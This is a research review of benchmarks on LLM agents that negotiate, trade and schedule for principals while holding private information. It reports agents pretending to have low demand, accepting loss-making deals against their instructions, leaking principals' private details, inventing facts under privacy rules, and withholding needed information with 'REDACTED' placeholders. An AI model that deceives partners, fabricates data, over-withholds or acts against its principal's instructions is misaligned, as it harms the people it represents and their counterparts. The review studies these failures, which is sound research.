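In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) compare agents with a theoretical solution in much more detail. A seller makes goods for 30 each, and a buyer resells them for 60. They negotiate over a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. The seller knows only that the two are equally likely. Both agents know everything else, including the profit formulas. They take turns making offers and sending messages for up to ten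 rounds, and get nothing if they fail to agree.

When demand is high, the best order is 80 units, with an expected surplus of about 2,160; when demand is low, the best order is 40 units, with an expected surplus of about 960. A payment of 3,480 for 80 units would split the high-demand surplus evenly, giving each side about 1,080.

Each agent also has a discount factor, which sets how much a profit loses value with each round of delay. At 0.9, a profit in the next round is worth 90 percent of the same profit now, and at 0.4 it is worth 40 percent. The less patient agent is in a weaker position because it loses more by waiting.

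This affects whether a buyer with high demand should pretend that demand is low. When the buyer has a factor of 0.4 and the seller 0.9, the theory gives the buyer about 13 percent of the surplus, so an honest buyer with high demand gains about 280. If it could convince the seller that demand was low, it would get 40 units on the terms for low demand, sell all of them, and gain about 360. If the surplus were split evenly, the same lie would reduce its gain from 1,080 to 720.

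The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly from the other's behaviour. If the buyer goes first, its offer reveals its demand and the seller accepts at once. If the seller goes first, it makes an offer that only a buyer with high demand would accept, and a buyer with low demand makes an acceptable counteroffer in round two. Agreement therefore takes 1.25 rounds on average. The published solution covers only cases in which the seller goes first, so Liang and Xu derived the solution for cases in which the buyer does.

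Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations. In the main experiment, each model played itself 240 times, 15 times for each of 16 combinations of demand, first proposer and patience. The table groups the models by their developers' product tiers.

| | Agreement | Rounds | Surplus captured | Surplus after cost of delay | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
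| Middle tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Older, cheaper models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | 0% |

The better models found better contracts but took longer, and after discounting for delay, the three groups scored almost the same. Qwen3-Max captured 98.7 percent of the surplus before discounting but 50.8 percent after, because it took 3.75 rounds on average. How much the delay matters depends on the agent's owner. A round takes these agents seconds, and the discount factor is only a number in their instructions, so Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test.

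The loss-making deals are a more practical concern, because agents had instructions to reject them. Almost all came from two models that do not reason at length before answering. In self-play, one side accepted a loss in 36.2 percent of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's. In 109 of 138 cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from resale. These deals caused only 12 percent of the shortfall in total surplus, for the same reason that a price of 75 goes unnoticed in the first example. Every agent in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition used GPT-4o-mini, so the competition's findings about style may not hold for models that calculate more reliably.

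Removing messages made little difference in Liang and Xu's experiment. Agents captured 92.8 percent of the surplus with numerical offers alone, compared with 95.4 percent when they could also send messages. The offers carried much of the information about demand. Buyers that went first asked for an average of 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low. Verbal claims about demand, unlike offers, don't commit the buyer to anything.

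### How the agents departed from equilibrium

Sellers that went first proposed an average of 60.5 units, which is close to the average of the two possible demands but wrong for either one. In equilibrium, the seller uses its first offer to find out which kind of buyer it faces. The agents instead started from a compromise and adjusted it, and Liang and Xu identify this as a cause of the extra rounds.

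The agents also divided the surplus more evenly than predicted. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, it received 40 percent instead of 13 percent. When the seller was much less patient, the buyer received 71 percent instead of 91 percent. A principal with a strong bargaining position would therefore have lost money by delegating to these agents, and one with a weak position would have gained.

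Buyers with high demand sometimes tried to pass as buyers with low demand, as the theory predicts. But they did this least often when they were impatient, which is when it benefits them most. The agents seem to have known the tactic without working out when to use it. This evidence comes from a classification of the agents' written reasoning, so it is less reliable than evidence from their offers.

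Four factors together explain only about 15 percent of the variation in how agents divided the surplus, and Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90 percent of that explained variation. Their calculation omits the model's developer, which mattered about as much as patience in the raw averages. The buyer's share averaged 40 percent for OpenAI's models, 50 percent for Google's and 70 percent for Alibaba's.

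The experimenters also tested whether an owner should tell its agent how patient the owner really is. When the owner's real discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if their instructions gave 0.9. However, both agents were told the 0.9 figure as a fact. In a real sale the other side would have no reason to believe it, so the gain would probably be smaller.

### What self-play hides about a seller

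Liang and Xu also paired the top models from different developers. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus for each pairing, including self-play.

| | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| **Gemini-3-Pro buys** | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| **Qwen3-Max buys** | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

In self-play, Qwen3-Max buyers took 91.4 percent of the surplus. That result alone can't show whether the model is a strong buyer or a weak seller, but the rest of the table suggests it is both. It took the largest share of any buyer against every seller, and gave up the largest share of any seller against every buyer. In self-play the model always reached a deal, and buyer and seller together captured nearly all of the surplus, but a company that used it to sell to Gemini-3-Pro would have kept only 21 percent.

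Most of Liang and Xu's table fits a simpler explanation than their conclusion that bargaining power depends on the pairing: each model has one level of skill as a buyer and another as a seller. They also rank Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest model in cross-play. Its average share as a buyer was 66.7 percent, compared with about 60 percent for Qwen3-Max, but Gemini-3-Pro had the advantage of buying from Qwen3-Max, which Qwen3-Max could do only in self-play. When the two bought from the same seller, Qwen3-Max did better.

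### Sales in which no deal may be possible

A good deal always exists in the supply game. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether agents can walk away when no good deal exists. A buyer and a seller negotiate over an item from Craigslist or Amazon, each with a private price limit. In 400 of the 600 test cases, the buyer's limit is higher than the seller's, and in the other 200 no price suits both. Agents make binding offers through one function and send messages through another, so software can distinguish offers from remarks about prices.

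Software that fails to detect agreements correctly can distort the results. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) first found a large advantage for structured negotiation over free conversation, but much of it disappeared when they corrected such errors. After the correction, structured negotiations always ended in a deal, while free conversations did so in 29 of 30 negotiations with one model and 28 of 30 with the other.

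Bergemann and colleagues had five models play every role against every model, in 15,000 negotiations. The table shows each model's share of the surplus multiplied by its deal rate, which is its owner's overall gain as a share of the available surplus.

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
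| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

The strongest seller, o3, opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then made large concessions and still closed 95.6 percent of the possible deals. Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and had the smallest share and the lowest deal rate, so conceding quickly didn't help it reach agreement. The comparison covers only five models, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. The instructions also recommended aggressive opening offers, so the results may partly reflect how well each model followed that advice.

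Deal rates ranged from 86 to 98 percent, but for the Craigslist items, a high rate did not require bargaining. The experimenters drew both limits from ranges based on each item's past prices, so a fixed price at 90 percent of the lowest past price would close about 89 percent of the worthwhile Craigslist deals and capture about 98 percent of the surplus. The agents could look up past prices but did not know the ranges, so they could not have calculated this rule. Its performance still suggests that bargaining mostly affected how the gains were divided rather than how much value the trades created.

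When no price would benefit both agents, one can still gain while the pair loses. Suppose an item costs the seller 40 and is worth 35 to the buyer, and the seller agrees to sell for 30. The buyer gains 5 and the seller loses 10, so the pair loses 5 overall. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sellers accepted a bad deal in 11.5 percent of these cases and Gemini-2.5-Flash sellers in 9.5 percent. o3 sellers never did, so self-play would have missed the problem.

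### Training agents to hold out or to close

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. Next, they negotiated against GPT-4.1 and were trained through reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for their results.

Imitation raised the models' share of the surplus per completed deal in every role, often doubling it, but it made some of them too unwilling to compromise. The larger model's deal rate as a seller against GPT-4.1 fell from 97.3 to 49.3 percent. Its share per completed deal rose from 39.4 percent to between 51 and 68 percent, depending on the item's value, but its overall share, which counts failed negotiations as zero, fell from about 38 percent to no more than about 34 percent. The smaller model benefited much more. As a buyer, its overall share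 rose from about 12 to 28 percent because it closed more deals and got better terms.

Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect. The larger seller's deal rate rose to 99 percent, and its share per deal fell back to 40.2 percent. Bergemann and colleagues trace this to the reward, which mainly consisted of the agent's share of the surplus plus credit for valid actions and consistent offers. An agent got zero for its share whether it walked away or accepted a loss, so closing a deal could raise this part of the reward but never lower it. For example, this part of the reward gave a seller with a cost of 40 no reason to prefer no deal to a price of 30.

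The flaw affected what the smaller model learned. When no good deal was possible, it made loss-making sales against o3-mini, an opponent it had not met in training, in 4 percent of cases before imitation, 0.25 percent after imitation and 6.5 percent after reinforcement learning. The larger model stayed at or below 0.25 percent throughout, so a more capable model may be less vulnerable to the flaw. Bergemann and colleagues suggest penalizing accepted losses and training against a variety of opponents, but they have not tested either.

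### Protecting a principal's position

*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures two ways in which an agent can fail its principal, the person or company it represents. The agent may reveal facts that the other side can exploit, such as a buyer's maximum budget, or let misleading information from the other side change its decision. The benchmark has 10,298 cases from settings such as bargaining, complaints and financial advice.

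To measure leakage, they give the agent's reply to an opponent model that has not seen the principal's private record. The opponent writes down what it can infer, and a judge compares this with the protected facts. Each fact has a weight *w* from 1 to 3 for how damaging it would be, and a score *s* from 0 to 1 for how much of it the opponent recovered. Leakage is

*L* = Σ*wᵢsᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*.

If a reply reveals a maximum price with weight 3 but not a moving date with weight 1, its leakage, *L*, is 3/4. A silent agent would have no leakage, so the judge also gives a rating, *U*, for how far the reply advances the principal's task. In training, the reward for a reply is *U* − 0.5*L*.

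In the tests of misleading information, the agent sees reliable evidence mixed with material such as invented endorsements or false urgency, and has to choose the option that the reliable evidence supports.

| Model | Leakage | Progress on task | Right decision despite misleading material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3% | 65.8% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | 65.0% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 37.0% | 58.1% | 58.6% |
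| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 5.6% | 62.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 57.7% | 52.5% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 19.0% | 59.5% | 65.7% |

Training sharply reduced leakage without making the agents less useful. More than 80 percent of the reduction remained against an opponent they had not trained with, so the benefit was not limited to one model. Asking a model to reason about loyalty was less reliable. It lowered GPT-5.5's leakage to 16.3 percent but slightly raised Claude Opus 4.8's, to 12.5 percent. When the trained agents still leaked, they often did so by supporting a legitimate request with a private detail that nobody had asked for.

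An agent could also protect its principal by lying. To check, Huang and colleagues had a judge examine 500 replies from each small model before and after training, and people reviewed the replies it flagged. At most 3.1 percent of replies contained false or misleading statements, and the rates were similar before and after training. This is good evidence that the agents learned to withhold facts rather than invent them. But the check covered only single replies, and a longer negotiation would give the opponent more chances to press for an answer. The benchmark also doesn't measure how much money a leak costs, since its conversations don't lead to a price.

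### Auctions and bluffing with several players

Some auctions remove the reason to hide a value. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, bidding your true value is always a best strategy. Bidding less can't lower the price you pay if you win, but it can lose you the item. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 such auctions with each of two models. One model bid its exact value every time. The other did so in only 3.3 percent of cases, though it usually bid close to its value. The agent that valued the item most still won every auction, so the final allocation didn't show that one model was departing from the best strategy.

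*Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) uses a longer contest based on a card game. Four players compete to collect complete sets of animals over 50 to 60 turns. They buy cards in auctions, and a player can challenge a rival for an animal they both hold by making a face-down offer of money cards. The rival sees how many cards are in the offer but not their value, and some are worth zero. It can accept the offer unseen and hand over the animal, or make a hidden counteroffer, in which case the higher offer wins. The rules allow bluffing, so deception counts as a skill in this benchmark.

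Seven inexpensive models and three simple programs played 242 games. Gemini 3 Flash won 72.9 percent of the games in the main ranking, but a program that tracks cards and money ranked above the other six models. The models had access to the same public information as the program, but they often bid more money than they had, raised their own bids, or started challenges with no money. Müller and Müller set the models' reasoning effort to low, so the results probably understate what they could do with more reasoning.

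Overpaying less did not guarantee a better result. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano won a challenge against a counteroffer, they paid about two and a half times the minimum they needed, the lowest multiple of any player. The card-tracking program paid four or five times the minimum, but it bought cards that completed valuable sets and finished second of the ten players. GPT-5.4 Nano finished seventh and Haiku ninth.

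## Sharing enough to coordinate while keeping private details back

Forcing agents to disclose everything helped them in HiddenBench, where nothing they knew was confidential. But agents that act for different people may know things those people want to keep private, even from friendly partners.

Suppose two assistants have to find an hour for Ana and Ben to meet, and Ana has a medical appointment on Tuesday morning. If Ben's assistant proposes that time, Ana's assistant only needs to say that she is unavailable then. Mentioning the appointment would reveal something about her health without helping them schedule the meeting.

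Sharing too little can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose two slots remain. Tuesday afternoon would cause Ana 3 units of inconvenience and Ben none, while Thursday would cause Ben 1 unit and Ana none. If both assistants say only that either slot is possible and then pick at random, the average inconvenience is 2 units. If Ana's assistant adds that Tuesday afternoon would be difficult, they can choose Thursday and reduce the inconvenience to 1 unit, without Ben learning why Tuesday is difficult. The assistants can choose a slot using only availability and inconvenience, so the reasons can stay private.

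### Scheduling from private calendars

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sets up a controlled version of this problem. Five agents each manage a calendar with 16 slots. Each slot is free or holds a movable errand, an earlier meeting or a fixed commitment. Five meetings arrive one after another, each involving three of the agents. The agents exchange messages, and then each participant separately enters the meeting in its own calendar and moves whatever is in the way. The meeting counts only if all three choose the same slot and any earlier meetings they moved still match on everyone's calendar.

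In 45 games, moving an errand always costs 1. In another 45, it costs 1, 2 or 3. The agents saw these costs as 1, 10 and 100, because models in pilot runs had treated 1, 2 and 3 as nearly the same. Each calendar entry also has a private description, such as a session at an eating disorder clinic, which is never needed for scheduling. The instructions forbid agents from sharing their cost functions but let them describe a move as difficult.

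A solver that sees all the calendars finds the cheapest schedule. The experimenters then score each agent on five measures:

- **Success:** the share of its meetings that the team scheduled.
- **Excess cost:** its cost above what the solver would have imposed on it for those same meetings.
- **Messages:** how many it sent per scheduled meeting.
- **Unfairness:** how far its excess cost was from the average in its game.
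- **Leakage:** how much the other agents learned about which of its slots were occupied.

They measure leakage by asking every agent after each round how its beliefs about the others' slots have changed, on a scale from −3 to 3. Only changes towards the truth count, and a change of 3 counts as one slot. They subtract five slots per agent per game to allow for necessary communication.

Each cell gives the result for games with uniform costs, then for games with varied costs. The games mixed different models, so each result also depends on the model's teammates.

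| Model | Success (%) | Excess cost | Messages | Unfairness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.6 / 84.4 | 0.18 / 0.38 | 3.21 / 3.24 | 0.40 / 0.96 | 19.2 / 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.7 / 84.2 | 0.26 / 0.43 | 3.46 / 3.50 | 0.59 / 0.91 | 13.7 / 12.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 93.3 / 79.3 | 0.40 / 0.53 | 2.96 / 3.76 | 0.49 / 0.66 | 10.5 / 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9 / 81.7 | 0.44 / 0.36 | 3.07 / 3.40 | 0.62 / 0.75 | 8.9 / 8.1 |
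| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.2 / 78.5 | 0.25 / 0.59 | 3.36 / 3.56 | 0.47 / 0.72 | 8.9 / 7.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 83.2 / 76.8 | 0.40 / 1.49 | 3.08 / 3.44 | 0.54 / 1.38 | 5.4 / 4.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0 / 77.0 | 0.44 / 0.24 | 3.11 / 3.20 | 0.53 / 0.63 | 5.3 / 3.5 |

### Whether leakage buys better schedules

Models that leaked more private details generally scheduled more of their meetings. Across the seven models, the correlation between leakage and success is 0.58 with uniform costs and 0.95 with varied costs. More leakage also went with lower excess cost, strongly when costs were uniform (−0.80) but only weakly when they varied (−0.36). Seven models are too few to show that leakage caused the better results.

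A comparison within games is more informative. Agents leaked an average of 4.71 slots when they spoke first about a meeting and 3.78 when they spoke later, but their excess cost was about the same, so the extra disclosure didn't get the first speaker a better deal. It may still have helped the group, since somebody has to make the first proposal.

What an agent discloses also matters. GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick leaked similar amounts of private information in the varied-cost games, but GPT-5.4 Mini's excess cost was six times as high. In a search of the messages, GPT-5.4 Mini proposed slots as often as other models but mentioned its own costs or constraints 6.3 percent of the time, compared with 29.2 percent for the others. Its partners therefore had little basis for sparing it an expensive move. GPT-5.4 Mini may have applied the ban on sharing costs too broadly.

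The cost measure leaves out meetings that the team failed to schedule, so Llama's low cost makes it look better than it is. In games where the team scheduled every meeting, Llama exceeded the solver's cost 41.9 percent of the time, about as often as GPT-5.4 Mini, compared with 11.5 percent for Claude.

Zou and colleagues also ran four conventional scheduling programs with the same private calendars. The table gives their results with varied costs.

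| Program | What participants send | Success | Excess cost | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMAP | The cost of every slot, to one organiser | 100% | 0.32 | 12.4 |
| DSM, broad offers | Scores for up to 12 slots at a time | 99.1% | 0.46 | 23.6 |
| SD-MAP | Possible or impossible, for one slot at a time | 63.1% | 3.64 | 0.1 |
| DSM, narrow offers | Scores for up to 2 slots at a time | 48.9% | 2.08 | 0.0 |

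These leakage figures are based on the fixed meaning of each message, so they can be compared with each other but not with the figures for language agents. The two programs that leaked almost nothing failed often. But DSM with broad offers leaked nearly twice as much as IMAP without producing better schedules, so disclosing more doesn't always help. IMAP's score somewhat understates its leakage, because it counts only whether a slot was possible and not the exact costs that IMAP sends. The language agents weren't allowed to send those costs, so IMAP's perfect success rate is a high standard for them.

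### The cash machine

In one of the COMMA puzzles, the solver has to make a withdrawal or deposit at a cash machine with an expert's help, and is instructed not to tell the expert its PIN or balance. Ossowski and colleagues found that the two AI models that did best on the task, GPT-4o (47 percent partial success) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (27 percent), also revealed the PIN most often. The reasoning model o4-mini kept the details private more often but scored only 17 percent.

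The human solvers completed all ten of their games without revealing any private details, so the task doesn't require disclosure, even though the models' results look like a trade-off. A model that gets stuck early also has fewer chances to mention its PIN, so its silence may not be due to discretion. Comparing leaks only in games that reached the same screen would help to separate discretion from lack of opportunity.

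### Completing a task under a privacy rule

*PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 100 office tasks, such as producing a joint schedule or table. The agents in each pair represent different organisations and hold different records, and each has one privacy rule. Some rules forbid repeating an original value, such as an exact figure, so the agent has to generalise it. Others forbid disclosing a particular part of the records. A pair achieves joint success only if it meets every task requirement and breaks neither privacy rule.

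The table gives averages over four partner models, grouped by the model that started the conversation.

| First agent | Task completed without privacy rules | Task completed with rules | Rules kept | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81.8% | 71.3% | 74.0% | 54.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 51.0% | 41.3% | 71.0% | 30.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31.8% | 33.3% | 67.5% | 19.8% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 39.3% | 46.3% | 69.5% | 18.5% |

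The evidence is mixed for Park and colleagues' conclusion that privacy rules substantially impair collaboration. Under these rules, the average share of requirements met fell for all four models, by 3.1 to 8.4 points, but the share of tasks completed in full fell for two models and rose for the other two.

Joint success is low partly because it requires agents to both complete the task and keep the rules. If the two were unrelated, GPT-5.1's joint success would be about 53 percent (0.713 × 0.740), close to the actual 54.3, so there is no sign that its success depended on breaking the rules. Qwen's 18.5 percent is far below the 32 percent expected by the same calculation, which suggests that its successes often involved breaking them. But one of the Qwen results can't be right. With GPT-5.1 as its partner, Qwen reportedly completed 64 of 100 tasks and kept the rules in 71, so at least 35 runs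 must have met both conditions, but the reported joint figure is 30.

Some agents in the failed runs were too cautious, in two ways. In a sample of 100 failed runs, 35 contained placeholders such as "REDACTED" where the partner needed information. In 41, an agent altered or invented facts because of its privacy rule. An invented figure protects the real one, but the partner may include it in the joint document without knowing it is false.

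Among 720 runs with the lowest privacy score, three quarters had their first breach within three turns. The privacy instructions in the agents' main prompt helped, since the share of runs that kept the rules fell by 14.3 percentage points without them. Asking agents to reason about the rules step by step did not raise joint success.

### Choosing who hears what

When there are more than two agents, a fact may be appropriate to share with one colleague but not another. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 160 workplace scenarios for three to five agents, which can post to the whole group or send private messages. In one scenario, a manager, a human resources agent and a finance agent plan layoffs. The human resources agent must share the relevant policy without revealing that a particular employee is on protected leave.

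Four scores range from 0 to 1. The disclosure score rewards sharing permitted facts through the right channel and keeping secrets. The inquiry score rewards asking the right agent for missing facts, and the speed score rewards getting those facts early. The violation rate is the number of serious leaks divided by the number of private facts in the scenario.

GPT-5 had the best results of the six models, but its inquiry score never exceeded 0.29. In about 80 percent of failed inquiries across all the models, an agent never asked. This fits the earlier finding by Peng and colleagues that sharing works better when agents also ask for what they need.

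The lowest violation rates mostly came from agents that sent few messages. With a basic prompt, DeepSeek-R1's rate was 0.015 and GPT-5's was 0.081. But DeepSeek-R1's teams sent an average of only 4.1 messages per scenario, while GPT-5's sent 47. Averaged over all the prompts tested, GPT-5 leaked about a quarter as often per message as DeepSeek-R1.

YS and colleagues also tried a "coach", a second call to the same model that analyses what the other agents know and want before each turn. It cut GPT-4o's violation rate from 0.092 to 0.019 and raised its disclosure score from 0.438 to 0.523. They take such results as evidence that sharing and privacy need not conflict. The disclosure score gives credit for keeping secrets, so some of its rise follows from the lower violation rate. But the speed score also rose, from 0.159 to 0.351, so the agents got the facts they needed sooner while leaking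 less.

### How experimenters detect a leak

The main methods differ in what they can catch. Suppose Ana's assistant has to keep her medical appointment private.

| What the assistant writes | Search for "medical appointment" | Judge checking each message | Test of what a recipient can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ana has a medical appointment" | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| "Ana is seeing her oncologist" | Missed | Caught | Caught |
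| "Ana cannot do Tuesday", three weeks in a row | Missed | Missed | Possibly caught |

Searching messages for exact text is easy to run and repeat, and it detects a leaked PIN better than a leaked medical history. It can miss even a PIN if the agent writes the digits as words. In 504 earlier CalBench games, a search for 27 keywords found only 35 messages that revealed what a calendar entry was about, but agents could have hinted at others without using those words. A different search found 6,971 messages in which one agent appeared to pass on another's availability, so a fact can also spread beyond the agent its owner trusted with it.

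Park and colleagues use software to look for exact values from the agent's records, then have a judge examine the flagged text. The judge can give partial credit if the agent tried to respect the rule, but paraphrases that the software misses never reach the judge. The scores agreed well with the researchers' own ratings of 80 conversations (rank correlation 0.87).

A judge that reads everything can recognise paraphrases but makes other mistakes. In SOTOPIA-TOM, two of the researchers checked the judge's decisions on 30 transcripts. It was right 94.7 percent of the time overall but only 82.1 percent of the time on privacy violations. Its errors on violations often came from mistaking the mention of a topic for the revealing of a secret. Differences of one or two points between models' violation rates are therefore weak evidence. The judge is also instructed to look for individual statements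 that reveal a secret, so it would probably miss a secret that can be pieced together from several harmless messages.

Suppose 2 percent of people have weekly treatment on Tuesday mornings and decline meetings then 95 percent of the time. Everyone else declines 20 percent of the time, independently each week. If Ana declines one Tuesday morning meeting, the probability that she is having treatment is about 9 percent. After three refusals, it is about 69 percent, even though none of her messages breaks a rule against mentioning her health. A weekly staff meeting would also explain the refusals, so a real observer should be less certain.

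CalBench's questions about beliefs are designed to detect such inferences, but only those about which slots are occupied. *Loyal Agents* similarly asks an opponent model what it can infer from a reply. Both methods depend on how well the observer reasons, so a weak observer can make a careless agent look discreet. When an outside judge read the messages that CalBench's agents had received, it found about two and a half times as much leakage as the agents had reported.

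The agents' reports are also noisy. Only 53 percent of the belief changes they reported were in the right direction, compared with 59 percent of the changes the judge inferred. Some errors are expected, since an agent that says a slot is possible may mean that it can move an errand. But wrong changes count as zero instead of offsetting correct ones, so even random guesses would register as leakage. The differences between models are more trustworthy than the absolute amounts, because every model faced a similar mix of observers.

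### One score or a curve

YS and colleagues combine their measures into a single score:

(disclosure × inquiry × speed × (1 − violation rate))^(1/4).

They argue that high efficiency can't compensate for privacy violations, but the formula allows it to. A violation rate of 0.25 lowers the score by only about 7 percent (0.75^(1/4) ≈ 0.93), while doubling the inquiry score raises it by 19 percent. With the basic prompt, Llama 4 Maverick had a violation rate of 0.243 and scored 0.379 overall, while DeepSeek-R1 had a violation rate of 0.015 and scored only 0.239. The formula does stop a silent team from scoring well, but it penalizes serious leaks only lightly.

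The results for GPT-5 show what a single score can hide.

| Prompt | Disclosure | Inquiry | Speed | Violation rate | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.751 | 0.216 | 0.981 | 0.081 | 0.526 |
| Reasoning about privacy | 0.751 | 0.252 | 0.925 | 0.038 | 0.592 |
| Coach | 0.776 | 0.288 | 0.986 | 0.055 | 0.621 |
| Running record of others' beliefs | 0.767 | 0.278 | 0.992 | 0.076 | 0.605 |

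The coach beats the basic prompt on every measure, and it beats the running record on every measure except speed, where the difference is tiny. The combined score isn't needed to rule out either one. Choosing between the coach and reasoning about privacy is harder, because the coach coordinates better but leaks almost 50% more private details. The coach has the higher combined score, but a hospital might reasonably choose the privacy prompt. People who role-played five of the scenarios had a combined score of 0.84, so better agents could probably improve on both options.

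A single all-or-nothing score is easier to justify when any breach is unacceptable, as with a PIN. PAC-BENCH's joint success rate is such a score, but readers also need the separate task and privacy rates to see where agents failed. When leakage is a matter of degree, a curve is more useful because each owner can decide how much privacy to give up for a better result.

Drawing a curve of success against leakage requires testing the same system at several levels of caution. CalBench's seven models can't be used for this because they differ in much more than caution. Its two DSM programs come closer, since they differ mostly in how many slots they offer and how heavily they penalise disclosure. Moving from the open settings to the private ones cut leakage from 23.6 to zero and success from 99.1 to 48.9 percent. Tests at settings in between would show how much of that leakage the program could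 avoid before its success rate began to fall.

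## Unfamiliar partners, agent-run markets and failures in working systems

Every calendar in CalBench was written for the benchmark, so the researchers could calculate the best schedule and knew what each agent had left out. Agents in everyday use will deal with partners their developers have never seen, and often nobody will know the best possible result. Researchers have studied conditions closer to everyday use in a contest, two agent-run markets, and transcripts of agent teams at work.

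### A contest with secret partners

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference. Concordia is a program that simulates social situations in text. Agents describe what they want to do, and a "Game Master" decides what happens, tells each agent what it observes, and calculates the scores.

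The contest used five kinds of situation:

- **Pub coordination:** friends with different favourites choose where to meet, and pubs sometimes close unexpectedly.
- **Haggling:** merchants bargain over prices.
- **Labour action:** workers decide whether to strike, which raises wages only if enough of them join.
- **State formation:** two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders while their leaders try to satisfy their own villagers.
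- **Reality show:** contestants talk and then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does.

Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all running on Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the surrounding software, such as an agent's memory or its method of calculation. They practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 new ones with background players the teams had not met.

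In "resident" mode, most of the group used the entrant's strategy, which tested whether its cooperation survived a few outsiders. In "visitor" mode, a minority used the strategy and had to adapt to the others' habits. A few groups were uncooperative, so an agent that always cooperated could be exploited.

The organisers rescaled each score so that 0 was the lowest possible result in its scenario and 1 the highest. If scores could range from 2 to 12, for example, a 7 would become 0.5. They ranked the agents with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, because raw scores from different scenarios are hard to compare. The best agents then played each other.

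The average score was 0.426, and only five agents clearly beat a baseline called the "rational agent". Several participants said their agents had scored much higher in practice, so parts of their designs probably suited only the practice scenarios. The new scenarios may also have been harder. The top three agents stayed the same under several ranking methods, which suggests that their advantage did not depend on the Elo system.

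Before the contest, the organisers labelled the skills that each situation required. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where the labels included persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. But in the published list, only the pub situation has the coordination label, and every situation except haggling has the persuasion label. The lower scores for those two labels could therefore reflect anything else that made the pub situation hard or haggling easy.

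The contest also had no solo baseline, and the small model sometimes produced irrelevant text. The results are better evidence that a cooperative strategy can fail to transfer than of how well current models cooperate with strangers.

### Ordering from simulated restaurants

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents buy for customers and sell for businesses. A customer might want two dishes from a restaurant with parking. The customer's agent doesn't know which businesses offer both dishes and parking, or at what price, and the businesses don't know the customer's budget or preferences. The agents search, exchange messages, make proposals and pay.

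A customer's gain from a purchase is

*U* = *VF* − *P*,

where *P* is the price and *V* is twice the average price of the wanted items. *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Suppose the dishes cost $20 on average, so *V* is $40. Buying them for $17 from a restaurant with parking gains the customer $23. Buying them for $17 from one without parking loses $17, so an agent that forgets to ask about parking can do worse than one that buys nothing.

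GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for customers when the search results were chosen to contain the three best matches. With an ordinary text search, the proprietary models still beat a rule that bought from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignored amenities, so the agents got useful private information by talking to businesses.

Longer lists of search results reduced customers' total gain. When the number of results rose from three to 100, the gain fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (at minimal reasoning) and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, much as agents in the privacy tests often failed to ask for missing facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better, so an agent has to compare the answers as well as ask more questions.

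Agents tended to accept the first proposal they received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time across models. Bansal and colleagues describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for businesses that respond first. That ratio is imprecise because agents rarely chose the third proposal, and it was only 4.5 for GPT-4.1 in one test. If the competing offers were equally good, the customer lost nothing by taking the first. But the same habit would hurt customers in a large market where early offers are often poor, which may help explain why longer lists led to worse results.

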